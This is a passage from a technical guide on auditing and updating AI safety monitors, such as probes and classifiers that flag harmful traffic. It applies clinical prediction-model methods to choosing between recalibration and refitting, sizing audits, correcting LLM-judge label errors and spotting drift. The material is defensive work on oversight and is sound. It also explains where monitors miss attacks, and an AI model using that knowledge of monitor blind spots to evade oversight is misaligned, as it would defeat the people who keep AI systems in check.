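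A slope below 1 therefore isn't enough to tell an operator whether to recalibrate or retrain. It often comes with weaker discrimination, because a high score is weaker evidence of harm when harmful and harmless cases score closer together. Overfitting can cause a low slope, but Binuya and colleagues report that a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome can too. The operator has to check how well the monitor ranks harmful cases above harmless ones to see whether rescaling is enough.

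### When AUC falls but the weights are right

A lower AUC doesn't prove that the monitor has got worse either. Suppose a monitor scores a third of cases at 0.1, a third at 0.5 and a third at 0.9, and each score equals the fraction of cases with that score that are positive. Its AUC is 0.86. The company then installs a filter that removes the most obvious cases at both ends, and the remaining cases score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in equal parts. The scores are still exactly right, but AUC drops to 0.68 because the remaining cases are more alike and so harder for any monitor to tell apart.

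Clinical researchers call the make-up of a group of patients its case mix. In *External validity of risk models* (2010), Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg proposed benchmark values to separate the effect of case mix from that of incorrect weights. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg explain how to compute the main one in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (2016). For each case in the audit, the operator takes the monitor's probability and draws an artificial label with that probability, so that a case scoring 0.30 is labelled harmful in 30% of draws. The operator then computes AUC against the artificial labels, repeats both steps at least 100 times and averages the AUCs. This average is the AUC the monitor would have on these cases if its probabilities were correct.

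The difference between the original AUC and the benchmark shows the effect of case mix. A gap between the benchmark and the AUC on the real labels means that the probabilities are wrong. In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the weights stayed correct while patients became more alike. AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 and the benchmark was 0.88 to 0.89, so case mix explained the fall. In another, patients became more varied while the input's effect weakened. The benchmark rose to 0.96 while AUC stayed at 0.92, so the probabilities were wrong even though AUC had not changed.

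In that second result, a new slope would have corrected the probabilities without new weights. The simulated model had only one input, so refitting could stretch or shrink its scores but not reorder them, and the refitted model's AUC was also 0.92. To find out whether new weights would help, an operator also has to compare the old monitor's AUC with that of a refitted one.

Nieboer and colleagues applied both comparisons to a model that predicts death after brain injury, which had an AUC of 0.71 in the trial where they built it. In one later study, its AUC was 0.68, the benchmark was 0.69 and the refitted AUC was 0.68, so the AUC fell because the patients were harder to tell apart. In another study, its AUC was similar, at 0.69, but the benchmark and the refitted AUC were both 0.74, so new weights would have ranked those patients better.

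This model had three inputs, whereas a probe with thousands of weights can separate a few hundred labelled cases perfectly by memorising them. The probe's refitted AUC therefore has to be measured on cases not used in the fitting. The benchmark also treats the monitor's scores as accurate probabilities, which makes sense only if they were well calibrated at launch.

Researchers can also measure how different the two groups of cases are. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues train a separate model to predict whether a patient came from the old data or the new. If it does little better than chance, case mix is unlikely to explain a change in performance. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, propose another way to separate the effect of case mix from a failure of the prediction model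 to generalise.

According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024), the kind of prediction determines which measure should change when the mix of cases changes. A diagnosis infers a cause from its effects, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever. If only the frequency of the infection changes, calibration changes but AUC stays the same. A prognosis infers an effect from its causes, as when a doctor predicts a heart attack from age and cholesterol. If only the mix of ages and cholesterol levels changes, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUC usually changes. Van Amsterdam argues that a change in AUC may not justify refitting a prognostic model.

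Data on heart-disease models fit the theory, but the evidence is limited. Across 1,170 validation studies, the variance of changes in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of those studies concerned diagnostic models. A monitor that infers a user's intent from a message is probably like a diagnostic model, while one that predicts whether an agent's command will do damage is closer to a prognostic model. Many monitors do both. Van Amsterdam also points out that if AUC and calibration both hold steady in a new setting, the setting may not have been very different, so the result is weak evidence that a model will keep working after a real change.

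### From finding to repair

The table below combines these measures. The rows on the intercept, the slope and refitting follow the advice of Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues for clinical models. "Required recall" means the recall the operator needs within the permitted false-positive rate.

| Finding in the audit | Repair |
|---|---|
| Intercept away from 0, slope near 1, required recall within reach | New intercept or moved threshold |
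| Slope away from 1, curve straight in log-odds, required recall within reach | New intercept and slope |
| Curve bends but keeps rising, required recall within reach | Flexible recalibration |
| Required recall within reach in each subgroup, but not with one threshold for all | Separate map for each subgroup |
| AUC lower but equal to the benchmark, required recall within reach | None for the ranking |
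| Required recall out of reach, refitted monitor reaches it on unseen cases | Refitting or fine-tuning |
| Required recall out of reach, refitted monitor does no better | New inputs or a new structure |

An operator whose harmful and harmless traffic have become harder to tell apart may end up in the last row. Even if the old weights are as good as any on the existing inputs, the monitor can still miss too much harm, and new labels for the same inputs won't fix that.

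Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues tested a model for blood clots in the leg, which they had built on data from 1,295 primary-care patients. In another group of primary-care patients, its AUC was 0.76, against 0.79 originally, with a calibration intercept of −0.52 and a slope of 0.90. They judged that replacing the model's constant was enough. Among hospital patients, the AUC rose to 0.85, but the intercept was 0.64 and the slope 1.12, so they corrected both. Clots were about as common in the hospital group (23%) as in the original group (22%). Comparing base rates would have missed the miscalibration, because the model predicted fewer clots among the hospital patients based on their recorded characteristics.

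A slope of 0.90 and a 0.03 fall in AUC are small enough changes that they could be due to chance. There are formal tests for choosing between neighbouring levels of repair, but any such choice depends first on how many harmful cases the audit contains.

### How many harmful cases an audit needs

If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, 10,000 randomly chosen cases will contain about ten harmful ones. If the monitor catches eight of them, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. An operator couldn't tell from this audit whether the monitor met a requirement of 70% recall.

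With 100 harmful cases, a measured recall of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. With 400, the margin is about 4 points. The margin is roughly twice the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), where *n* is the number of harmful cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Finding the first 100 by random sampling would take around 100,000 labels.

Labelled harmful cases are the bottleneck. With 10,000 harmless cases, an operator can measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. The operator can therefore reset a threshold with some confidence that it will flag 1% of harmless traffic, but still know almost nothing about how much harm it catches.

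The calibration intercept is also imprecise when there are few harmful cases. With ten, its margin of error is at least 0.6 in log-odds, so the true odds of harm could easily be nearly twice or half the estimate. Estimating the slope and the curve takes even more data, because it requires harmful cases across the whole range of scores.

A common clinical rule is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, though Binuya and colleagues found some papers that recommend 200 of each. The rule is meant to give an 80% chance of detecting a departure from a chosen value, such as a slope of 1. In *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) caution that even larger samples can give imprecise estimates. They cite a review of COVID-19 models in which 79% of the published validation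 studies had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome. Each subgroup that the operator wants to judge separately must also meet the rule.

A small audit can leave it unclear whether a model needs recalibrating or retraining. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a model for lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 100 patients from another site, 25 of whom had the condition. The intercept was −1.043, the slope was 1.133, and AUC rose from 0.708 to 0.718. These estimates suggest that correcting the intercept would be enough, but the 95% interval for the new AUC ran from 0.576 to 0.831, so the model might have ranked patients much worse than before, or much better.

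The labelled sample used to audit a monitor can still be far smaller than the dataset needed to retrain it. For clinical models, *Learning from drops* distinguishes between a validation sample, which must be large enough to estimate performance precisely, and a development sample, which must be large enough to fit the model.

### Sampling by score

Operators can find more harmful cases for the same money by labelling more of the high-scoring traffic. Suppose a monitor with a threshold of 0.10 has scored a million cases, of which 1,000 are harmful. The operator has a budget of 10,000 labels and divides them among three bands:

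| Score | Cases | Truly harmful | Labelled | Weight | Harmful cases expected in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | 2,000 | 700 | 1,000 | 2 | 350 |
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 5 | 40 |
| Below 0.01 | 988,000 | 100 | 7,000 | 141 | 0.7 |

The sample should contain about 390 harmful cases, compared with ten in a random sample of the same size. It overstates the monitor's recall, because 350 of the 390 (90%) lie above the threshold, while the true recall is 70%. The operator corrects for this by inverse weighting, which weights each labelled case by the number of cases it represents. A case from the top band represents two, since the operator labelled half of that band. The 350 harmful cases found there count as 700, and the 40 from the middle band count as 200.

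The recall estimate is weakest in the bottom band, which holds 100 harmful cases that the monitor confidently scored as harmless, spread among 988,000 others. Labelling 7,000 cases from this band has about an even chance of finding none of the harmful ones. If it finds none, the estimated recall is 700 out of 900, or 78%. If it finds one, that case counts as 141 and the estimate falls to 67%. Finding none is also compatible with up to about 420 harmful cases in the band, which would put the true recall as low as 53%.

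Operators most want to know about confident misses, since a new kind of attack may produce many of them. Labelling more cases in the upper bands won't find them. User reports, a second monitor of a different design and deliberate test attacks can turn up examples. These examples prove that the monitor has a blind spot, but their sampling rate is unknown, so the operator can't weight them into an estimate of overall recall.

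Weighting is essential for recall, AUC and the false-positive rate. It matters less for calibration when cases are chosen by score, because the share of harmful cases at any given score stays the same, but choosing cases by label changes that share. *Patterns of External Validity*, online material for a textbook on clinical prediction models, demonstrates this by keeping every patient with the outcome and half of those without. The intercept shifts by log 2, or about 0.69, although nothing is wrong with the model. An operator who adds known violations to an audit and then ignores the sampling will also see a calibration error that the monitor doesn't have. Labels can also be misleading when the monitor's actions affect the outcome, as when it blocks a command before any damage occurs.

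### Errors in the labels

Labelling thousands of cases by hand is expensive, so operators often use a language model as judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how a judge's mistakes distort a measured rate. Let θ be the true base rate, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. The share of cases that the judge labels harmful is on average

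*p* = θ*r* + (1 − θ)*f*.

When harm is rare, the second term dominates. Suppose the true base rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful cases and mislabels 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 random cases, it labels nine of the ten harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones as harmful, so the base rate appears to be 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

The judge's errors distort the other measures more. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 80%, a false-positive rate of 1% and an AUC of 0.99, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. It flags about seven of the nine real violations and one of the 100 false ones, so its measured recall is about 8 in 109, or 7%. Its measured AUC is about 0.54. Based on these labels, a monitor that works well would appear to need retraining.

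Solving the equation for θ gives a correction:

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Here it gives (0.0109 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.1%, which is the correct rate. In practice, people have to estimate *r* and *f* by labelling some of the cases the judge labelled, and a small error in *f* can be larger than the base rate itself. If people check 1,000 harmless cases and find that the judge mislabelled ten, *f* could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected base rate anywhere from zero to 0.6%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and the audit's own. They also suggest starting with about ten human labels of each kind, then using the judge's early error rates to decide where further labels would narrow the interval most. When harm is rare, most of the further labels should go to harmless cases.

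For a monitor audit, an easier remedy is often to have people review every case that the judge labels harmful. In the example, that means 109 reviews, which would remove the 100 false violations and leave nine real ones. The judge's misses would remain, and they matter most when the monitor misses the same cases. The audit then counts those attacks as harmless cases that the monitor correctly passed, so the measured recall is too high. People can detect this only by also labelling a sample of the cases that both systems passed, where harmful cases are rarest.

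## Choosing the smallest update that suffices

A larger repair always fits the labelled cases at least as well as a smaller one, because it has more numbers to adjust. Some of the better fit may be real, but some is overfitting, which means matching accidents of the sample that won't recur in new cases. An operator who picks the best-fitting repair will always refit, and will sometimes get a worse monitor.

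### The closed testing procedure

Vergouwe and colleagues designed a sequence of tests for deciding how much of a model to re-estimate. The tests measure fit by log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all the new cases, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A harmful case contributes log 0.80, or −0.22, if the model scored it 0.80, and −2.30 if the model scored it 0.10.

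Each test compares the refitted model with a smaller repair. The test statistic is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. If the smaller repair is really enough, the statistic will on average be about equal to the number of extra quantities that refitting estimates, because each one fits a little noise. The chi-square distribution gives the value that the statistic would then exceed only 5% of the time. For a model with *p* weights and a constant, the procedure is as follows:

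1. Compare the refitted model with the original, which has *p* + 1 fewer quantities to estimate. If the difference is not significant, keep the original and stop.
2. Compare the refitted model with a new intercept, which has *p* fewer. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept and stop.
3. Compare the refitted model with a new intercept and slope, which has *p* − 1 fewer. If the difference is not significant, adopt the new intercept and slope. Otherwise, adopt the refitted model.

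The table gives the statistics for Vergouwe and colleagues' three clinical examples, with the value needed for significance in brackets.

| Refitted model against | Prostate cancer (278 men) | Brain injury (822 patients) | Childhood fever (2,019 children) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 326 (15.5) | 27 (16.9) | 36 (22.4) |
| New intercept | 7.3 (14.1) | 27 (15.5) | 34 (21.0) |
| New intercept and slope | Not reached | 18 (14.1) | 33 (19.7) |
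| Outcome | New intercept | Refitting | Refitting |

The prostate model was badly wrong, with an intercept of 2.58, but its slope was 1.01. Once it had a new intercept, refitting its seven weights improved the statistic by only 7.3, about as much as seven unnecessary changes would by chance. Yet the refitted weights looked very different. One biopsy grade's weight went from −0.05 to −1.74, and another's changed sign. Refitting did not improve AUC and left the predictions too extreme, with an estimated slope of 0.86 in future patients. That slope fell to 0.76 when Vergouwe and colleagues refitted the model on only the first 100 men.

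Testing each repair separately against the original would not have prevented this mistake, because all three were significantly better than the original prostate model and the tests gave no reason to prefer the smallest. Running separate tests also makes a false alarm more likely. In simulations where the original model needed no repair, the closed procedure selected a repair in 7% to 8% of the smallest samples and 5% to 6% of the largest, close to the intended 5%.

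The other two examples ended in refitting, which brought little practical benefit beyond the 0.01 rise in AUC. R², a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes a model explains, did not rise. The fever model had needed little correction, since its intercept was −0.18 and its slope 0.96.

The outcome can also depend on which cases happen to be sampled. When Vergouwe and colleagues drew small samples from the fever data, the procedure kept the original model in 65% of them and refitted it in 30%. Two operators auditing the same traffic could therefore reach opposite decisions. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction models*, on deaths after heart-valve replacement, checks for this by repeating the whole procedure on 1,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the original data. The share of samples that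 lead to each repair shows how firmly the data support the choice.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the smaller repair is good enough. An audit with ten harmful cases is too small to show that other weights would do better, so the procedure could easily keep a monitor that now misses half of all attacks. The operator has to check separately whether the monitor can reach the required recall within the permitted false positives.

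### When the audit is very large

High-volume monitors have the opposite problem if labels are cheap. A real improvement adds to the test statistic in proportion to the number of cases, while the value needed for significance stays the same. In the brain-injury example, 822 patients gave a final statistic of 18, which is 11 more than the 7 expected by chance. Suppose refitting a small monitor with the same number of weights helped only a hundredth as much per case. With 100,000 labelled cases, the statistic would average about 20, well above the 14.1 needed for significance, so the procedure would usually recommend refitting for a benefit that no user or reviewer would notice.

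This happened on a smaller scale with Van Calster and colleagues' pregnancy model, described earlier. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. On 1,422 later patients at the original hospital, recalibrating with a new intercept and slope lowered the score from 0.172 to 0.158, and refitting lowered it to 0.157. On 873 patients at another hospital, recalibration lowered it from 0.286 to 0.267, and refitting lowered it to 0.266. Recalibration achieved at least nine-tenths of the improvement from refitting in each group, but the procedure selected refitting in both, with *p* values below 0.0001.

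Van Calster and colleagues defend refitting by arguing that average performance can hide better predictions for individual patients. After refitting, the model gave a higher average probability to what actually happened. Their argument is good when the weights have clearly changed and the sample is large. However, statistical significance doesn't measure whether the improvement is large enough to justify refitting. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) warns that a large sample can reveal an error too small to matter in practice, and advises setting the acceptable error in advance based on how people will use the score.

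The operator can set a minimum gain in recall, at the permitted false-positive rate, that would justify testing and deploying a refitted monitor. Suppose that minimum is 5 percentage points. On 400 harmful cases that neither monitor was fitted on, the recalibrated monitor catches 280 and the refitted one catches 292. The refitted monitor catches 30 cases that the other misses, but misses 18 that the other catches. Its recall is 3 points higher, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 6.4 points, so the operator can't tell whether the gain reaches the minimum, or whether there is a gain at all. If 4,000 harmful cases gave the same proportions, the interval would run from 1.9 to 4.1 points. The refitted monitor would then be better, but by less than the minimum, and the operator should keep the recalibrated one.

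### A test for any type of model

The closed procedure requires a model with a likelihood and a known number of weights, which suits regressions but not decision trees or neural networks. Davis and colleagues developed a bootstrap test that needs neither. It draws many random samples of the new cases with replacement, applies every candidate repair to each sample, and measures accuracy on the cases left out of that sample. A repair that mostly fits noise does badly on the left-out cases. The test then selects the simplest repair whose accuracy is not significantly worse than the best one's.

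In simulations, the recommendation depended on what had changed:

| Simulated change | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | No update |
| Mix of patients | No update or modest recalibration |
| Outcome rate | New intercept |
| Relation between inputs and outcome | Refitting |

These results match the theory of the repairs, but the test is cautious when data are scarce. For two models of hospital admissions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the test chose simpler updates on small samples than later performance suggested were best. In very large samples, it has the same weakness as the closed procedure, because even a trivial difference becomes significant. An operator can avoid this by choosing the simplest repair that performs within a fixed margin of the best.

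*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a later trial in which Davis and colleagues used the test for six years on a model of kidney injury after a heart procedure. They used monitoring to decide when to update the model and the test to decide how. With one retraining and two recalibrations in that time, the model was better calibrated than the original, which overpredicted risk. They also compared it with a model retrained every year.

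### Repeated updates in hospitals

An operator will have to update a monitor many times, so errors from one update can carry over into the next. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested this in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, using a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted it to 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died. They then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, testing each version on the next quarter's patients. Mortality in this later period was 13.2%. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths, and each refit estimated 15 quantities.

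The table compares updates based on the latest quarter alone with updates based on the latest eight quarters.

| Strategy | Brier score, one quarter | AUC, one quarter | Slope, one quarter | AUC, eight quarters | Slope, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.608 | 0.80 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.607 | 0.92 |
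| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.600 | 0.64 |
| Always refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Refitting on one quarter's data made predictions far too extreme. A slope of 0.02 means that when one patient's predicted log-odds of death were 1 point higher than another's, the actual difference was about 0.02. With eight quarters of data, refitting was much more stable but still ranked patients no better than updating the intercept alone. No strategy made this a strong model. Giving every patient the later period's average risk of 13.2% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.115, only slightly worse than the best result.

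Closed testing performed poorly here, although it was meant to prevent overfitting. With one quarter of data, it refitted the model in five of 24 quarters. Each update built on the previous one, so a bad refit could stay in use until a later test replaced it. When Schnellinger and colleagues used two quarters of data, the procedure never refitted, and the slope was 0.77. It refitted five times with four quarters of data and four times with eight, with lower slopes both times. A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single decision, so an operator who runs the test every week will get false alarms regularly. Confirming the result on a second sample before deploying a refit would guard against this.

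The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test, because treatments, vaccines and the virus itself changed within months. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) used records of 34,912 patients at 12 hospitals in New York to build and test three models of 28-day survival. One was a regression called NOCOS, and another was a boosted-tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Survival rose from 77% in the earlier patients to 89% in the 25,677 later ones. After every 500 new patients, the system checked each model's calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 0.03.

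| Update | NOCOS calibration error | NOCOS AUC | Trees calibration error | Trees AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.758 | 0.109 | 0.762 |
| New intercept | 0.021 | 0.753 | 0.015 | 0.759 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.755 | 0.016 | 0.759 |
| Refitting | 0.014 | 0.749 | 0.015 | 0.749 |
| Extension | 0.019 | 0.758 | 0.017 | 0.736 |

A new intercept removed more than four-fifths of the calibration error in both models. Refitting and extension barely improved on that, and they lowered the AUC of the trees. The result for trees is useful evidence for AI monitors because trees are not weighted sums of their inputs. Levy and colleagues chose a new intercept for the trees and a new intercept and slope for the regressions, partly because those updates need fewer patients. The small changes in AUC after recalibration are consistent with the earlier argument about ranking, because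 each update used a different constant, so patients from different periods could change places in the combined ranking.

Neither study shows how many labels a refit needs to match a smaller update, but Ma and colleagues measured this directly. They built a score from 14 questions in a 2015 survey of American high-school students to identify those who had attempted suicide in the past year, then applied it to national surveys from 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. Its AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 and its calibration slope between 0.99 and 1.01, but it overestimated risk in three of the four years. They updated the score with 250 to 4,000 labelled records, repeated this 50 times for each survey, and tested every version on students from other sampling areas.

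With 250 records, including only 19 to 27 reported attempts, refitting lowered AUC by about 0.04. A new intercept gave a higher AUC and a lower Brier score than refitting in all 50 repetitions of every survey. With 1,000 records, calibration came close to ideal in 76% to 88% of repetitions with a new intercept, 66% to 84% with a new intercept and slope, and 22% to 70% with refitting. With 2,000 records, the new intercept brought calibration close to ideal in 92% to 100% of repetitions. Ma and colleagues caution that these figures apply to this score and these surveys, and are not general minimums.

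In 2021 the old score was already well calibrated, and updating it on small samples only added random error. Newer data did not reliably help either. A score built on the 2021 survey had an intercept of −0.157 in 2023, almost the same as the −0.148 of the 2015 score. A constant calculated from base rates would again have been wrong in 2023. The share of students reporting an attempt had risen from 8.6% to 9.5%, which would imply adding about 0.11 to the log-odds, but the score was too high and needed to be lowered.

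In all these hospital and survey comparisons, the old model still ranked cases well, so refitting could improve little. They don't show that recalibration beats refitting when a model no longer ranks cases well. Refitting can do harm even with a large sample. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) covers simulations by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of surviving patients it correctly did not flag) after retraining.

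### A probe with 4,096 weights and 300 labels

These clinical models had from a handful to a few dozen weights. The linear probe described earlier has 4,097 parameters to refit, enough to memorise 300 labelled cases even if the labels are random.

The closed procedure isn't valid here, because its formula assumes many more cases than weights. A perfect fit gives the refitted probe a log-likelihood of zero, the highest possible value. If the old probe had become useless and scored every case 0.50, the test statistic would be 300 × 2 × log 2, or about 416. With 4,097 extra quantities, the formula requires about 4,250 for significance. The statistic would reach that only if the old probe typically gave the actual outcome less than a 0.1% chance. An operator who used the formula would therefore almost always keep the old probe, no matter how badly it ranked cases.

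Clinical rules of thumb are no more practical. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 10 cases in the rarest outcome category for each weight, and preferably 20. The probe would therefore need roughly 41,000 to 82,000 harmful cases. If 0.1% of traffic were harmful, finding 41,000 of them by random sampling would take about 41 million labels.

But this rule applies to ordinary refitting, which treats every weight as unknown. Developers normally train probes with a penalty on large weights, and nearby activations often carry overlapping information, so a probe can work with far fewer examples than the rule suggests. Because the number of weights alone can't determine whether a refit is safe, the operator has to compare the refitted probe with a recalibrated version of the old one on cases not used to fit either one, as the Davis test does.

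If only 30 of the 300 labelled cases are harmful and the operator sets ten of those aside to compare the repairs on recall, a single case changes a repair's result by 10 percentage points. Cross-validation lets all 30 contribute to the estimate, although its margin of error is still wide. The operator splits the cases into, say, five groups, fits each repair on four groups and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every group has been tested on. Near-copies of the same attack must stay in one group, or a probe that has memorised them will score too well.

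### Pulling new weights towards old ones

An operator who has too few labels for a full refit, but whose monitor needs more than a new slope, can use the middle option mentioned earlier and pull the new weights towards the recalibrated old ones. This means choosing the weights *w* that minimise

prediction error on the new cases + λ × (squared distance between *w* and *w*₀),

where *w*₀ is the set of recalibrated old weights. If λ is zero, this is an ordinary refit. As λ grows, the weights stay closer to *w*₀. Van Calster and colleagues chose λ by tenfold cross-validation. In their pregnancy data, ordinary refitting left the calibration slopes slightly low, and the penalty corrected this.

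Suppose the old value of one weight is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the estimate from the new data alone is 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Averaging the two values in proportion to one over their squared standard deviations gives (16 × 1.0 + 4 × 2.0) / 20, or 1.2. With sixteen times as much new data, the standard deviation of the new estimate falls to 0.125 and the combined estimate becomes 1.8.

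The penalty developers normally use on probes pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their old values, which discards what the old probe had learned. Ma and colleagues tried stronger penalties of this kind, but these did not make refitting on 250 records work. They did not test pulling weights towards the old values. Steyerberg and colleagues did, and their preference for smaller updates, mentioned earlier, came from samples ranging from 200 heart-attack patients (14 deaths) to 10,000 (700 deaths).

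The method can also give older evidence less influence over time. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (Tanner, Keogh and colleagues, 2023) treats the previous weights as a starting belief and divides its variance by a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1. In the example above, a factor of 0.5 doubles the variance of the old weight, so the combined weight becomes 1.33 instead of 1.2. In a simulation with a new treatment and little new data, this approach ranked patients better than refitting the model or leaving it alone. On British COVID-19 records, however, no method was best on every measure. Levy and colleagues also tried a version on their logistic regression, where it had a calibration error of 0.024, compared with 0.015 for a new intercept and slope.

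Pulling towards the old weights helps only if they are still roughly right. *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) varied the distance between the old and new weights in simulations. Using the old weights gave the lowest error when the distance was small, but could do harm when it was large. If an update to the guarded model rotates its activations by 90 degrees, as in the case described earlier, the old weights point in a useless direction and the penalty hinders the necessary change. The operator can first realign the old weights using unlabelled prompts, then use the realigned weights as *w*₀.

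Other penalties suit other kinds of change. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) first fits one model to patients with all diagnoses, then estimates a correction for each diagnosis. It penalizes the absolute size of each correction, which tends to leave many weights unchanged. This would suit a monitor when only a few of its inputs have changed meaning. When an update adds a new input, there is no old weight to pull towards, so *Improving prediction models with new markers* pulls the new input's weight towards zero.

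A simpler way to keep weights near their old values is to start training from them and stop early. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise exchanges that might lead to significant harm. They then continued training on a few labelled examples from more realistic datasets. Just 32 examples improved AUC. When examples were scarce, the continued probe did much better than one trained on the same examples alone, and the artificial data still helped with 256 realistic examples. But half of the examples in each set were high-stakes. An operator whose traffic is 0.1% harmful would need to label about 16,000 random examples to find the 16 harmful ones for a similar set of 32.

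### Fine-tuning fewer numbers

Large text classifiers have too many weights to refit them all on a small sample. Low-rank fine-tuning, often called LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a restricted correction to them. A language model stores its weights in tables called matrices, and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA writes the correction to that matrix as the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The correction can change how the classifier combines features, so unlike recalibration, it can change the ranking of cases.

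But 300 labels are still far too few to determine each of the 65,536 numbers for every corrected matrix. Low-rank fine-tuning saves memory and limits how the classifier can change, but it doesn't prevent overfitting. The operator still needs to stop training when performance on unseen cases gets worse, and to include examples of older attacks so the classifier remains able to detect them.

A linear probe has a single list of weights, not a matrix, so low-rank fine-tuning in this form doesn't reduce the number of weights to estimate. The operator can instead restrict the update by finding the ten directions in which activations vary most on recent traffic, which requires no labels, and letting the probe's weights change only along them. Including a new constant, the operator then has 11 numbers to estimate instead of 4,097. If the information about harm lies outside those ten directions, the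 restricted probe can't recover it, however many labels the operator adds.

All of these methods change the scores of both harmless and harmful cases, so an operator who adopts one has to reset the threshold using harmless cases not used in training. The monitor will separate harmful from harmless cases better on its training data than on new data, so a threshold based on training scores will usually flag too much ordinary traffic.

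## Warning signs available before labels arrive

An operator may wait weeks for the labelled cases needed to choose a repair, but the monitor's scores and activations are available immediately. Statistics computed from them can show that the traffic has changed. Some methods also use these statistics to estimate the new base rate or the monitor's errors, but they rely on assumptions that the operator can't check without labels.

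### Signs in the monitor's own output

The simplest sign is a change in the flag rate, the share of cases that score above the threshold. If a monitor normally flags 10 cases in 1,000 and now flags 20, the increase is probably not due to chance. There may be more attacks, or more harmless requests that look like attacks.

Average confidence is a less useful warning sign. A monitor's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own verdict, so if it misses an attack by scoring it 0.01, it is 99% confident in the wrong verdict. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) warns against relying on confidence alone to detect failures after an embedding change.

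The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares two whole distributions of scores. At every possible score, the operator finds the share of old cases at or below it and the share of recent cases at or below it. The statistic is the largest gap between those shares. Here is an invented example with 100 old cases and 100 recent ones:

| Score | Old cases at or below | Recent cases at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
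| 0.01 | 60% | 45% | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 68% | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 96% | 90% | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 0 |

If no other score has a larger gap, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.22. For two samples of 100 from unchanged traffic, it would exceed 0.19 only about 5% of the time, so the traffic has probably changed. With a threshold of 0.50, the flag rate is still 1% and gives no warning. But the flag rate is better at detecting changes among the highest scores. If it doubles from 1% to 2% and nothing else changes, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is only 0.01, and detecting that would take about 37,000 cases in each sample.

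An operator can also compare the activations of old and new cases or, for a text classifier, their embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each input inside the classifier. A common measure, maximum mean discrepancy, adds the average similarity between pairs of old cases to the average similarity between pairs of new cases, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new cases. The result is close to zero if both groups come from the same distribution. It can reveal a new topic even if the monitor's scores look the same as before.

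When one monitor flags a case and another passes it, one of them must be wrong, even before a label shows which. If two monitors disagree on 6% of cases, at least one has an error rate of 3% or more. But monitors trained on similar data can miss the same attacks, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar signal from a single model. The method learns a range of plausible weights for the model's last layer, draws many versions from that range, and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the model's usual predictions. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates on samples of the old data.

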